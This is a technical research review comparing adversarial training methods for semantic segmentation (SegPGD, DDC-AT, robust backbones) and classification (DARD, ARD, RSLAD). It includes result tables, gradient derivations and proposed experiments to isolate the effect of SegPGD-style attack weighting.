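In 2024, Halmosi, Mohos and Jelasity, in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Semantic Segmentation*, questioned these results because the networks were nearly as accurate on clean images as undefended ones. Robust image classifiers usually lose some clean accuracy, so they suspected that the tests had been too easy. They ran ten attacks on every image and kept the most damaging result:

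- Four came from the SEA test suite, in a version with four attacks. One of the four used SegPGD's loss with a stronger optimizer.
- Two were new and used 200 steps of Adam, an optimizer that adapts its step sizes. One maximized plain cross-entropy, and the other reduced the cosine similarity between the logits and the correct labels.
- Four searched for the smallest perturbation that would fool the network and then cut it down to the budget of 8/255.

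The original SegPGD-trained networks were not public, so Halmosi and colleagues trained their own with the developers' code. For DDC-AT and for PGD training with half-clean batches, they used networks that Xu and colleagues had released.

No network trained on half-clean batches was robust. Across both architectures and both datasets, the highest robust pixel accuracy was 0.51% for PGD training, 0.19% for SegPGD training and 0.04% for DDC-AT. The smallest perturbations that fooled the networks trained with DDC-AT and SegPGD were at most about half a colour level, compared with a quarter of a level for undefended networks. Images contain only whole levels, so this difference has no practical value.

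An attack using Adam on plain cross-entropy, the loss that PGD uses, was enough to expose most of this weakness. It cut the accuracy of the four half-clean SegPGD networks to between 7% and 11%. Part of the difference from the 2022 results comes from the evaluation procedure. Gu and colleagues divided each image into overlapping tiles and averaged the predictions where tiles overlapped, which improves the scores, while Halmosi and colleagues attacked the whole image at once. Halmosi and colleagues report that they could reproduce the published figures with the original procedure.

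The retrained VOC network may be a poor copy of the original. Its clean mIoU was 51.6%, far below the 75.4% that Gu and colleagues reported, whereas the DDC-AT network lost only about eight points under the same change of procedure. But a better copy would probably have failed too, since all twelve half-clean networks failed, including eight that Halmosi and colleagues had not trained themselves.

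The gains in the 2022 table are therefore differences between networks that fail a stronger test almost completely. They show how long each network resists PGD with a fixed step size, which is a poor guide to its robustness. The gap G, which measures overfitting to an attack, was nearly as large as the score.

Halmosi and colleagues attribute the failure to the mix of clean and attacked images, because it was the main difference between these networks and the more robust ones they trained. It is less clear why the mix does so much harm. One possibility is that training on the clean half reinforces features that are accurate but fragile, while the three-step attack on the other half is too weak to remove them.

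### When the attack alters every image

Halmosi and colleagues also trained networks with both attacks on fully adversarial batches, keeping the other settings the same. The PGD setup they followed used three steps. The table shows percentages on clean images before the slash and under all ten attacks after it.

| Network and dataset | Accuracy, PGD training | Accuracy, SegPGD training | mIoU, PGD training | mIoU, SegPGD training |
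|---|---|---|---|---|
| PSPNet, VOC | 79.26 / 39.25 | 79.12 / 46.15 | 24.31 / 5.37 | 23.27 / 5.88 |
| DeepLabv3, VOC | 80.08 / 46.16 | 79.37 / 48.04 | 24.70 / 5.70 | 24.15 / 6.20 |
| PSPNet, Cityscapes | 83.83 / 51.45 | 83.32 / 69.84 | 32.74 / 16.37 | 31.19 / 20.29 |
| DeepLabv3, Cityscapes | 84.69 / 48.38 | 84.04 / 68.76 | 34.79 / 15.73 | 33.32 / 20.72 |

Models trained with SegPGD are more robust in all four settings and on both metrics. On Cityscapes, SegPGD training raises robust accuracy by 18 to 20 points. Each setting had only one training run, so the 1.9-point gain for DeepLabv3 on VOC could be noise, but a gain of at least 18 points on two architectures almost certainly isn't.

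The weights lower accuracy on clean images by at most 0.7 points and mIoU by at most 1.6 points. Fully adversarial training, which attacks every image, lowers clean mIoU much more. Undefended networks reach about 69% on VOC and 66% to 67% on Cityscapes, and fully adversarial training removes about two thirds of that on VOC and half on Cityscapes.

The VOC accuracies are inflated because background makes up 74% of the pixels in the validation images. A program that labelled every pixel "background" would score 74% accuracy under any attack, well above the SegPGD-trained PSPNet's 46.15%. The program's mIoU would be about 3.5%, not far below the network's 5.88%. When Halmosi and colleagues left out the background pixels, SegPGD training raised PSPNet's robust accuracy only from 8.15% to 9.06%. The evidence for the weighted attack therefore comes mostly from Cityscapes.

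Gu and colleagues found that the benefit nearly disappeared with seven steps on the same dataset, Cityscapes. Some of the 18-point gain may again be due to three-step PGD being weak there. Repeating the comparison with seven steps and fully adversarial batches would show how much of the gain remains.

### Does the gain hold against other kinds of attack?

A network trained with SegPGD might resist only attacks that resemble SegPGD. Halmosi and colleagues' appendix gives the accuracy under each attack separately, which makes it possible to check. (Its row names do not match the main paper, where the same numbers belong to different attacks. The names below follow the main paper, which also agrees with the authors' count of how often each attack was the most damaging.)

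The table shows pixel accuracy on Cityscapes, in percent, for networks trained on fully adversarial batches. It omits the four attacks that search for the smallest perturbation, because every network stayed above 81% against them.

| Attack | PSPNet, PGD | PSPNet, SegPGD | DeepLabv3, PGD | DeepLabv3, SegPGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain cross-entropy, Adam | 68.47 | 72.40 | 65.86 | 72.12 |
| Cosine similarity, Adam | 70.81 | 76.22 | 67.91 | 75.46 |
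| Jensen-Shannon | 54.49 | 73.93 | 50.45 | 72.57 |
| Masked cross-entropy | 56.90 | 75.82 | 51.88 | 74.26 |
| Masked spherical loss | 63.92 | 79.26 | 59.00 | 78.56 |
| SegPGD's loss | 54.76 | 74.41 | 51.38 | 73.10 |
| All ten attacks | 51.45 | 69.84 | 48.38 | 68.76 |

(The masked spherical loss lowers the correct class's logit, after rescaling the logits to a fixed length, and ignores pixels that are already wrong.)

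SegPGD training gives higher accuracy in every row, and also under the same six attacks on VOC. The gain is 15 to 22 points under the four losses that, like SegPGD, reduce or remove the influence of misclassified pixels, but only four to six points under plain cross-entropy and five to eight under cosine similarity. Most of the benefit is therefore protection against the kind of attack used in training, but some of it extends to other losses, even the one used to train the other networks.

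A large drop from the accuracy under plain cross-entropy to the accuracy under all ten attacks is also evidence of overfitting to the attack. On Cityscapes, the drop is 17.0 points for PSPNet and 17.5 for DeepLabv3 with PGD training, compared with 2.6 and 3.4 with SegPGD training. On VOC, weighting reduces the drop less, from 6.2 to 4.4 points for PSPNet and from 5.8 to 4.7 for DeepLabv3.

Plain cross-entropy is the PGD-trained networks' own loss, so it may be fairer to use SegPGD's loss for the SegPGD-trained networks. This gives differences of 4.6 and 4.3 points on Cityscapes, still far below 17. This is good evidence that the weighted attack reduces overfitting in segmentation, although the differences only approximate G because the test attacks are longer and better optimized than the three-step attacks used in training.

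SegPGD training changes which attack is strongest. Plain cross-entropy is one of the weaker attacks in the table against the PGD-trained networks, but it is the strongest single attack against the SegPGD-trained ones. When Halmosi and colleagues ranked attacks by mIoU, it did the most damage on two thirds of the images for the SegPGD-trained PSPNet. All ten attacks rely on gradients, so none of these results rules out gradient masking.

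### Robustness from a better starting point

Croce, Singh and Hein trained networks that were much more robust on VOC, and they did so without using a weighted attack. Segmentation networks usually start from a backbone trained to classify clean images from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Croce, Singh and Hein instead started from backbones already adversarially trained on ImageNet, then trained the whole segmentation network with plain five-step PGD at a budget of 4/255.

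Their main network, also used in the earlier comparison of attack losses, combined UPerNet with a modern backbone, ConvNeXt-T. Under SEA at 8/255, twice the perturbation limit used in training, it had 71.7% pixel accuracy and 34.6% mIoU on VOC. The PSPNet trained with DDC-AT had 0.0% on both measures in the same test.

That contrast exaggerates the effect of the starting point, because the two networks also differ in architecture, number of attack steps and batches. According to Croce, Singh and Hein's appendix, DDC-AT and SegPGD training used batches in which half the images were clean, while their own PSPNet was trained only on attacked images. That PSPNet, with a robust 50-layer backbone, reached 50.6% accuracy and 11.2% mIoU at 8/255. Gu and colleagues reported a higher mIoU, 17.0%, for their seven-step SegPGD network, but they tested it with only 100 steps of SegPGD.

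Comparing models within a single architecture better isolates the effect of the backbone. The table shows the pixel accuracy (in percent) of UPerNet with ConvNeXt-T on VOC under SEA.

| Starting backbone | PGD steps | Epochs | Clean | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 2 | 50 | 93.4 | 2.6 | 0.0 |
| Robust | 2 | 50 | 92.9 | 86.7 | 50.2 |
| Ordinary | 2 | 300 | 93.1 | 86.5 | 44.1 |
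| Ordinary | 5 | 50 | 91.9 | 86.7 | 65.3 |
| Robust | 5 | 50 | 92.7 | 88.6 | 71.7 |
| Ordinary | 5 | 300 | 92.8 | 88.6 | 71.5 |

Starting from a robust backbone helps roughly as much as training for six times as many epochs. With five attack steps and 50 epochs, it adds 6.4 points at 8/255, but the network reaches most of its accuracy without it. With two steps, the network has almost no robustness unless it starts from a robust backbone. Training can therefore fail because clean images are mixed in, or because a short attack is combined with a short training run from an ordinary backbone.

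The better networks also avoid the heavy loss of clean accuracy in Halmosi and colleagues' fully adversarial runs. Their smaller training budget, newer architecture and longer attack probably all contribute.

Croce, Singh and Hein tried their own attack losses in adversarial training and found no improvement over cross-entropy. They say this is because the properties that make the Jensen-Shannon loss good for attacking also make it bad for training. Training with a loss that hardly responds to badly misclassified pixels does little to correct them. SegPGD avoids this problem because it weights only the attack and updates the network with ordinary cross-entropy. The result is therefore not clear evidence against SegPGD's weighting, even though masked cross-entropy works much like its first step. The natural next experiment would be to train with SegPGD on fully adversarial batches, starting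 from a robust backbone.

### Small objects stay vulnerable

Halmosi and colleagues also ran their ten attacks on the robust UPerNet and confirmed its high accuracy of 71.84% and its mIoU of 32.79%. Accuracy on non-background pixels was 52.99%, so the network is robust on much more than the background. But they argue that the usual mIoU hides a serious weakness, because it pools each class's pixels over all the images before computing the overlap.

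Suppose one photograph contains a bird of 9,900 pixels and another contains a bird of 100 pixels. An attack makes the model misclassify every pixel of the small bird but none of the large one. If the pixels from both photographs are pooled, the score for "bird" is 9,900 out of 10,000, or 99%. If each photograph is scored separately, the scores are 100% and 0%, with an average of 50%.

With image-by-image scoring, the robust UPerNet's mIoU fell from 74.07% on clean images to 13.20% under attack. A larger version of the network did no better, at 12.89%. Halmosi and colleagues found that the attacks had removed small birds from the predictions entirely but left much of a large bird.

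On this measure, the robust UPerNet does about as well as their PSPNet trained with SegPGD on fully adversarial batches, which scored 13.31% on VOC, but the UPerNet is far better on clean images and on pooled mIoU. A large object influences the perturbation more because it has more pixels. SegPGD's weights don't depend on object size, so they are unlikely to help with small objects. Weighting by class would not fully solve this either, because the two birds belong to the same class.

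### Results from 2025 and 2026

Newer comparisons disagree about whether SegPGD training helps, and most of them use tests that Halmosi and colleagues' results cast doubt on. Song and colleagues retrained PSPNet and DeepLabv3 on both datasets with several attacks, using three and seven steps. Under PGD-20, SegPGD training gave a lower mIoU than PGD training in seven of eight settings. The worst case was PSPNet on Cityscapes with seven steps, where SegPGD training scored 15.98% and PGD training 20.70%. Gu and colleagues had found that SegPGD training gave a higher mIoU under the same test in all four PSPNet settings. Differences in implementation or between training runs could explain the reversal, and either would mean that gains of a few points in such tables deserve little trust.

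Two newer training attacks did better in Song and colleagues' comparison. RP-PGD (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2025), which is designed around image regions and class prototypes, beat plain PGD in all eight settings under PGD-20. Song and colleagues' own attack, EroSeg, beat plain PGD by 0.6 to 3.9 points. However, Zhang and colleagues mix attacked images into clean data, and Song and colleagues' training objective also includes a loss on clean images. The longest test in Song and colleagues' comparison was 20 steps of PGD. In 2022, networks trained on half clean images had done well in longer tests but still lost nearly all their accuracy against the ten attacks.

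*FSPGD* (Park, Park and Shin, 2025) provides more support for SegPGD training, but only with transferred attacks, which compute the perturbation on one network and apply it to another. On VOC, networks trained with SegPGD scored about two to five mIoU points higher than those trained with PGD. Under the paper's own attack, which disrupts a network's internal features instead of its outputs, the difference was four to eight points.

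Transferred attacks can make almost any network look robust. In Park and colleagues' tests, the most damaging transferred attack lowered the mIoU of a PSPNet trained with DDC-AT only from 74.0% to 66.1%, although DDC-AT networks have essentially no robustness to an attacker with access to their gradients. Croce, Singh and Hein saw the same effect at 8/255, where perturbations computed on an undefended network lowered the pixel accuracy of one of their robust networks only from 69.1% to 68.6%, while SEA lowered it to 33.3%.

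Training methods have improved more slowly than attacks. In 2025, *SemSegBench & DetecBench* collected published results for defended segmentation networks, including the robust UPerNet, and concluded that they still fell significantly short of reliable performance under attack. When Matyasko and colleagues tested their new attack in May 2026, they still used the DDC-AT networks from 2021 and the networks with robust backbones as their defended networks.

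## Does the same weighting work for image classification?

SegPGD's weights should have almost no effect in image classification, because each image has its own perturbation. In segmentation, the pixels of an image share one perturbation and pull it in different directions. DARD, which applied the weights to classification, makes networks somewhat more robust than standard adversarial training does. But it also trains them on the outputs of a second network, which alone could explain the improvement.

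### DARD and its attack

In *DARD*, Zou, Zhang and colleagues (2025) present Dice Adversarial Robustness Distillation (DARD) as an answer to three weaknesses of adversarial training. They say that it overfits to specific attack patterns, lowers accuracy on clean images and needs a lot of computation. They cite no evidence for the overfitting, and later write that PGD training makes networks withstand stronger attacks "while avoiding overfitting to specific perturbation patterns". The two statements are compatible if the first concerns only FGSM training, but then it does not apply to PGD training, the baseline that DARD has to beat.

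DARD's attack, Dice Projected Gradient Descent (DPGD), takes sign steps and clips them like PGD. At step $t$ of $T$ it tries to raise the loss

$$L_t = (1-\lambda(t))\,L_C + \lambda(t)\,L_W, \qquad \lambda(t)=\frac{t-1}{2T}$$

where $L_C$ is the loss on the images in the batch that the network currently classifies correctly and $L_W$ the loss on those it misclassifies. This is SegPGD's linear schedule with whole images in place of pixels, and Zou and colleagues give much the same reasons for it. They write that the late steps focus more on misclassified images, although, as in SegPGD, these never get the larger weight.

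DPGD also differs from SegPGD in using a Dice loss, which measures overlap between predictions and labels and is common in medical image segmentation. Zou and colleagues give no formula for this loss. They mention "dynamic step-size tuning and channel-wise gradient masking" in their introduction, but in their method section they use a fixed step size and no mask. (Masking here presumably means ignoring the gradient in some channels, not the other sense of the term, in which gradients fail to guide an attack.) DPGD therefore can't be reproduced exactly from their description.

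The other half of DARD is distillation, which trains one network, the student, to reproduce the output probabilities of another, the teacher. For a photograph of a cat, a teacher might output 0.80 for "cat" and 0.15 for "dog", which tells the student more than the bare label does. Goldblum, Fowl and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarially Robust Distillation*, combined this with adversarial training. Their method, ARD, is the main distillation baseline for DARD. It perturbs each image with ordinary PGD against the student and then minimizes

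$$(1-a)\,\mathrm{CE}\big(S(x),y\big) + a\,\tau^2\,\mathrm{KL}\big(S(x_{\mathrm{adv}}),\,T(x)\big)$$

$S$ and $T$ are the outputs of the student and teacher, CE is the cross-entropy, and KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. The constant $a$ balances the two terms. Dividing the logits by the temperature τ spreads the probabilities more evenly. The student learns to give the same answer on an adversarial image as the teacher gives on the clean one.

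Zou and colleagues print the same formula for DARD but describe the training in two other ways. Their explanation of the formula swaps the images, applying the true labels to adversarial images and the teacher's outputs to clean ones. In their experimental section, they say the student trains only on adversarial images, and its target is the average of the teacher's outputs on the clean and adversarial versions of each image. If the teacher gives "cat" 0.80 on the clean image and 0.50 on the adversarial one, the target for "cat" is 0.65. The experimental section probably describes what they ran, because it contrasts this procedure with a variant, TDARD, that also trains on clean images.

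### Why the weights drop out

Zou and colleagues do not discuss whether the weights can have any effect once each image has its own perturbation. The derivation below is original to this report and needs only the attack's update rule.

Suppose first that the loss is cross-entropy and that the network processes each image separately. Image $i$ has perturbation $\delta_i$, loss $\ell_i$ and weight $w_i$, which is $1-\lambda$ or $\lambda$. Of all the terms in the weighted sum, only $w_i\ell_i$ depends on $\delta_i$, so the step for that image follows

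$$\mathrm{sign}\Big(\nabla_{\delta_i}\sum_j w_j\,\ell_j\Big) = \mathrm{sign}\big(w_i\,\nabla_{\delta_i}\ell_i\big) = \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_{\delta_i}\ell_i\big) \quad\text{if } w_i>0$$

The right-hand side is the step that plain PGD takes. A positive weight changes only the gradient's length, which the sign function discards. *SegPGD* instead weights each term in a sum over pixels that share one perturbation, so the weights can change the sign of the sum's gradient.

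In this example, the two pixels from the earlier one, whose losses changed by 1 and −3 per unit of a shared input value, become two images with one input value each. The network classifies image A correctly and misclassifies image B. The attack runs for 20 steps of two levels, and the gradients stay constant.

| Step | λ | Weighted gradient, A | Weighted gradient, B | DPGD step, A and B | PGD step, A and B |
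|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | +2, 0 | +2, −2 |
| 2 | 0.025 | 0.975 | −0.075 | +2, −2 | +2, −2 |
| 11 | 0.25 | 0.75 | −0.75 | +2, −2 | +2, −2 |
| 20 | 0.475 | 0.525 | −1.425 | +2, −2 | +2, −2 |

In the segmentation example, the schedule reversed the direction of the attack halfway through. Here the weighted gradient for B grows by a factor of 19 between steps 2 and 20, but the step stays the same. Random positive weights would produce the same perturbations as the schedule.

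Classification also lacks the problem that the weights are meant to solve. Gu and colleagues point out that a classifier's loss already tracks the goal of the attack, since a higher loss makes an error more likely. A fooled image still gets a full-size attack step even when its weight is tiny, so neglect by the attack cannot cause it to be classified correctly again.

The DPGD update in Zou and colleagues' paper uses the sign function, and an attack without it could behave differently. If the attack stepped along the raw gradient, each image's weight would scale its step size. Dividing each image's gradient by its length, as is usual when the limit is on the total size of the perturbation, would remove the weights again.

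### Zero weights and batch normalization

The derivation needs a positive weight, but λ is zero at step 1. Images that the network already misclassifies at the starting point therefore do not change in that step, as image B in the table shows. This hardly weakens a 20-step attack, because 19 steps remain and, with steps of two levels and a budget of eight, eight steps are enough to move a value from one end of its range to the other. A two-step attack would lose half its steps on these images. If a program counts steps from 0 instead of 1, λ starts at −1/40 in a 20-step attack, and the first step lowers the loss of misclassified images.

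Batch normalization breaks the assumption that the network treats images separately. *Batch Normalization* (Ioffe and Szegedy, 2015) introduced it to stabilize and speed up training, and most image classifiers use it, including standard ResNets. In training mode, it shifts and rescales each internal activation by the mean and standard deviation over the current batch, so the output for one image depends on the others. In evaluation mode, it uses fixed averages instead, so the output for each image no longer depends on the rest of the batch.

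Simplifying Ioffe and Szegedy's gradient formulas shows how large the link is. For an activation with value $u_i$ on image $i$ in a batch of $m$ images,

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial u_i} = \frac{\gamma}{\sigma}\Big(d_i - \frac1m\sum_j d_j - \hat u_i\,\frac1m\sum_j d_j\,\hat u_j\Big)$$

Here $\hat u_i$ is the normalized value, σ the standard deviation over the batch, γ a learned scale, and $d_j$ the gradient that arrives from image $j$'s output. The two sums contain the terms from the other images. If the $d_j$ have similar sizes and random signs, each average is about 9% the size of a typical $d_j$ for a batch of 128.

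The image's own term dominates with equal weights, but may not with DPGD's. At step 2 of 20, a misclassified image's own term has a weight of 0.025, while the terms from correct images have a weight of 0.975. Nine percent of 0.975 is more than three times 0.025, so the step for the misclassified image would mainly raise the loss of other images by disturbing the batch averages. On the same assumptions, its own gradient would become the larger one around step 5. Misclassified images would also move at step 1, but only in ways that raise the loss of the others. Such perturbations have no effect on the finished network because it runs in evaluation mode.

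Zou and colleagues do not say whether their attack runs in training or evaluation mode, and existing code differs. Pang, Yang and colleagues (2020) found in *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training* that the original PGD training and the early-stopping study by Rice and colleagues generate adversarial examples in training mode, while TRADES uses evaluation mode. They trained six architectures both ways with ordinary PGD on CIFAR-10. Evaluation mode raised clean accuracy by 0.9 to 1.9 points, but AutoAttack accuracy changed by at most 0.34 points in either direction. So removing the link between images altogether made almost no difference to robustness. The unequal weights strengthen the link for a few steps, and the attack still has about 15 steps to correct the result.

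### Can the Dice loss rescue the weights?

The Dice loss could also make DPGD differ from PGD, depending on its formula. One version adds up everything, over all $N$ images in the batch and all classes:

$$D = 1 - \frac{2\sum_{i}\sum_{k} p_{ik}\,y_{ik}}{\sum_{i}\sum_{k} p_{ik} + \sum_{i}\sum_{k} y_{ik}}$$

Here $p_{ik}$ is the probability that the network gives class $k$ for image $i$, and $y_{ik}$ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. A softmax makes each image's probabilities add up to 1, and so do its label values. The denominator is therefore always $2N$, and the loss reduces to

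$$D = 1 - \frac1N\sum_i p_{i,y_i}$$

which is one minus the average probability of the correct class. Since cross-entropy is $\ell_i = -\ln p_{i,y_i}$, the gradients are related by

$$\nabla_{\delta_i} D = -\frac1N\,\nabla_{\delta_i}\,p_{i,y_i} = \frac{p_{i,y_i}}{N}\,\nabla_{\delta_i}\ell_i$$

The factor $p_{i,y_i}/N$ is positive, so both losses give the same sign step. For an image with a probability of 0.4 on the correct class in a batch of 100, the Dice gradient is 0.004 times the cross-entropy gradient. This derivation is also original. With this version of Dice and evaluation-mode normalization, DPGD is the same as PGD except for the idle first step.

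The same factor would matter in segmentation. It weights each pixel in proportion to the probability of its correct class, which is the same weighting that Matyasko and colleagues' Tsallis loss uses at $q=0$.

Other Dice losses behave differently, and the name alone doesn't show which one a program computes. *The Dice loss in the context of missing or empty labels* (2022) lists four choices of what to sum over before dividing, and found only one earlier paper that described exactly how it handled the batch. *Optimization for Medical Image Segmentation* (2020) reports that some versions square the probabilities in the denominator and others don't, and that segmentation was slightly better without squaring. MONAI, an open-source library for medical imaging, has switches for both choices and by default computes the loss separately for each item in the batch, according to the *Loss functions*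 page of its documentation.

The table shows the consequences for a classifier with softmax outputs, ignoring the small constants that programs add to avoid division by zero.

| Sums run over | Probabilities in the denominator | Same sign step as cross-entropy? | Links images? |
|---|---|---|---|
| All images and all classes | Unsquared | Yes | No |
| All classes of one image | Unsquared | Yes | No |
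| All classes of one image | Squared | Not always | No |
| All images and all classes | Squared | Not always | Yes |
| All images, one class at a time | Unsquared | Not always | Yes |

In the last row, for example, each class has its own fraction, whose denominator contains the probabilities the model assigns to that class for every image in the batch. The attack therefore pushes an image towards different wrong classes by amounts that depend on the rest of the batch. This could make the adversarial examples more varied than PGD's, or just weaker.

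λ may not matter even when the loss links images. DPGD's formula has one loss for the correctly classified images and another for the misclassified ones. If each is a Dice loss over its own group, a correctly classified image affects only $L_C$, and $1-\lambda$ again rescales its whole gradient. The schedule could change the direction of a step only if images with different weights shared one Dice fraction. So any benefit from this Dice loss would come from its shape or how it groups the images, not from the gradual shift that made SegPGD effective.

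### What Zou and colleagues measured

They trained ResNet-18, a common 18-layer classifier, on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and tested it at 8/255. "Gap" in the table is PGD-20 accuracy minus AutoAttack accuracy. All figures are percentages or percentage points.

| Dataset | Training | Clean | PGD-20 | AutoAttack | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Standard PGD | 81.33 | 49.68 | 46.63 | 3.05 |
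| CIFAR-10 | ARD | 84.01 | 50.71 | 45.78 | 4.93 |
| CIFAR-10 | TDARD | 85.88 | 44.35 | 42.58 | 1.77 |
| CIFAR-10 | DARD | 83.56 | 52.63 | 47.75 | 4.88 |
| CIFAR-100 | Standard PGD | 58.59 | 23.79 | 20.85 | 2.94 |
| CIFAR-100 | ARD | 59.50 | 25.61 | 21.54 | 4.07 |
| CIFAR-100 | TDARD | 65.06 | 24.33 | 19.60 | 4.73 |
| CIFAR-100 | DARD | 61.13 | 28.80 | 23.44 | 5.36 |

DARD has the highest AutoAttack accuracy on both datasets, 1.1 points above standard training on CIFAR-10 and 2.6 points above it on CIFAR-100. Its clean accuracy is also higher, by 2.2 and 2.5 points respectively.

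They do not overfit less to PGD, though. The gap is wider than with standard training, by 1.8 points on CIFAR-10 and 2.4 points on CIFAR-100. It is also wider as a share of PGD-20 accuracy (9% against 6% on CIFAR-10, and 19% against 12% on CIFAR-100). DARD's lead over standard training is two to three times as large under PGD-20 as under AutoAttack. The gap only approximates G, since Zou and colleagues do not say how many steps DPGD takes during training, but it gives no evidence that the weighted attack reduces the overfitting they set out to fix.

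The gap is about the same as ARD's on CIFAR-10 and 1.3 points wider on CIFAR-100. TDARD has the narrowest gap on CIFAR-10 but also the lowest AutoAttack accuracy of the four. Its drop in robustness is consistent with the segmentation results, where mixing clean images into the training batches reduced robustness far more.

Some of these differences are small enough to be partly due to chance. DARD's lead over standard training on CIFAR-10 is 112 of the 10,000 test images, and Zou and colleagues report one figure per method, with no spread over repeated runs. ARD's result on CIFAR-100 also looks odd, because its accuracy is 25.61% under PGD-20 but 21.60% under the basic iterative method, which is essentially PGD without the random start. For standard training and DARD, accuracy under the two attacks differs by at most 0.1 points.

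Well-tuned standard adversarial training outperformed DARD. Pang and colleagues trained the same kind of network, a ResNet-18, on CIFAR-10 with ordinary PGD and no teacher, and reached 48.51% accuracy under AutoAttack, against 47.75% for DARD. They also found that training details papers rarely discuss can affect results more than a new method does. On a larger network, lowering the weight decay, the penalty on large weights, from 0.0005 to 0.0001 cut AutoAttack accuracy from 52.19% to 46.43%. Replacing the usual optimizer with Adam lowered the ResNet-18's accuracy by 4.5 points. Softening the labels without a teacher, by moving 30% of the probability from the correct class to the others, raised its accuracy from 48.51% to 49.24%. A difference of one or two points between methods therefore means little unless everything else is the same.

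### The ablation, and the part played by distillation

Zou and colleagues ran the most relevant comparison. They replaced DPGD with 20-step PGD, kept the rest of DARD and retrained the ResNet-18. They report that DPGD gives "a more balanced performance" on clean and adversarial images. However, they show the results only as a chart, so readers can't get exact accuracies or compute the gap between PGD-20 and AutoAttack. They also don't state whether the two attacks used the same number of steps, starting points and normalization mode.

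If DPGD used cross-entropy, or the Dice loss that sums over everything, the derivation predicts practically no difference between the two versions. Any larger difference would have to come from another Dice formula, the unspecified mask or step-size rule, the normalization mode, or chance. The chart doesn't show which of these is responsible, and only the normalization mode and chance could produce a difference without a deliberate change to the attack.

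Another ablation removed the averaging and used only the teacher's outputs on adversarial images as targets. Zou and colleagues report, from the same chart, that full DARD again did better, and they conclude that both components help. But the averaging changes the student's targets, not how the attack searches, so a benefit from it would not be evidence for or against attack weighting.

Distillation with an ordinary PGD attack can produce larger gains than DARD. In *Revisiting Adversarial Robustness Distillation* (2021), Zi, Zhao and colleagues trained ResNet-18 students with ARD and with their method, RSLAD, which replaces every true label with the teacher's output on the clean image. The table gives results for each network's best checkpoint at 8/255, in percent.

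| Training | CIFAR-10, PGD-20 | CIFAR-10, AutoAttack | CIFAR-100, PGD-20 | CIFAR-100, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard PGD | 49.11 | 45.83 | 24.07 | 21.79 |
| TRADES | 52.66 | 49.23 | 27.79 | 23.94 |
| ARD | 52.05 | 49.19 | 29.16 | 25.65 |
| RSLAD | 54.24 | 51.49 | 31.08 | 26.70 |

Under AutoAttack, ARD improves on standard training by 3.4 points on CIFAR-10 and 3.9 on CIFAR-100. These gains are larger than DARD's on both datasets, and ARD's attack uses no weights. ARD and TRADES also both have higher absolute accuracy than DARD on the two datasets, and TRADES doesn't use a separate teacher.

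These ARD students are much more robust than the ones in Zou and colleagues' comparison, where ARD reached only 45.78% and 21.54%. The teachers are a likely reason. Zi and colleagues used large, robust teachers, with AutoAttack accuracies of 53.08% on CIFAR-10 and 30.03% on CIFAR-100. Zou and colleagues name ResNet-56 as DARD's teacher but do not report its robustness.

RSLAD's robustness depends heavily on the quality of the teacher's outputs. When Zi and colleagues used a teacher without adversarial training, RSLAD's AutoAttack accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 51.49% to 42.87%. With smoothed labels and no teacher, accuracy was 47.88%.

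The teacher, ResNet-56, may be smaller than the student, ResNet-18, although Zou and colleagues motivate DARD by the greater robustness of large networks. The CIFAR version of ResNet-56 in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (2015), the paper they cite for it, has 0.85 million parameters. Thakur, Chauhan and Gupta (2023) report in *Efficient ResNets* that the usual ResNet-18 has more than 11 million. Unless Zou and colleagues used a wider ResNet-56, the student has about 13 times as many parameters as the teacher.

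A small or weak teacher can still be useful. Goldblum and colleagues used ARD to train a small network from a larger teacher, an adversarially trained ResNet-18. The teacher had 44.46% accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack, and the student reached 50.22%. They found that a teacher's robustness is a poor predictor of its student's. When they distilled only on clean images, the ResNet-18's student reached 38.21% robust accuracy. A larger teacher trained the same way as the ResNet-18 had 45.75% robust accuracy, but its student reached only 5.46%. So DARD's gain over standard training could come from distillation even if its teacher was small or weak.

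Distillation also reduces robust overfitting, which can inflate its advantage in comparisons. In Zi and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiments, the standard network's accuracy under AutoAttack fell 2.2 points from the best checkpoint to the last, while the ARD student's fell 0.3 and the RSLAD student's 0.2. Zou and colleagues do not say which checkpoints they tested. If they tested the last ones, part of DARD's lead could come from reduced overfitting.

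The wider gap in DARD's results does not seem to be an inevitable effect of distillation. In Zi and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10, the gap between PGD-20 and AutoAttack was 2.9 points for ARD and 2.8 for RSLAD, slightly less than the 3.3 for standard training. On CIFAR-100, it was 3.5 points for ARD and 4.4 for RSLAD, compared with 2.3 for standard training. A weaker teacher, different training settings or the unspecified parts of DPGD could explain why DARD's gap is wide on both datasets.

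### An experiment that would isolate the weights

Zi and colleagues set a good example by varying the attack loss and the training loss independently. RSLAD's attack maximizes the divergence between the student's output on the perturbed image and the teacher's output on the clean one, which can change the sign of the gradient. These are their results on CIFAR-10, each after 300 epochs of training.

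| Attack loss | Training loss | PGD-20 (%) | AutoAttack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARD (cross-entropy) | ARD | 52.36 | 49.70 |
| RSLAD | ARD | 52.99 | 50.35 |
| ARD (cross-entropy) | RSLAD | 53.10 | 49.94 |
| RSLAD | RSLAD | 54.24 | 51.49 |

Changing only the attack raises AutoAttack accuracy by 0.7 points with ARD's training loss and by 1.6 points with RSLAD's, without widening the gap. So a better attack loss can help a distilled classifier. DPGD's weights need to be tested in the same way.

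The quickest version of the test requires no training. It runs PGD and the weighted attack on one batch of images against one trained network in evaluation mode, using the same random starting points and cross-entropy as the loss. The derivation predicts identical perturbations for every image that the network classifies correctly at the start, and a one-step delay for the rest. Any other difference would mean that the code does something besides weighting. Repeating the test in training mode, and then with the actual Dice loss, would show how much each changes the attack.

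A training experiment could then compare four attacks: cross-entropy and Dice, each with equal weights and with the λ schedule. All four should use the same student, number of steps, normalization mode, weight decay and rule for choosing the checkpoint. The experiment should run first without a teacher, so that distillation cannot hide or mimic an effect, and then with one teacher whose robustness is known. If the standard deviation of accuracy between runs were 0.3 points, five runs per attack would be enough to detect a difference of about half a point. The experiment should compare the attacks by AutoAttack accuracy, and also report PGD-20 accuracy to show the gap between the two.

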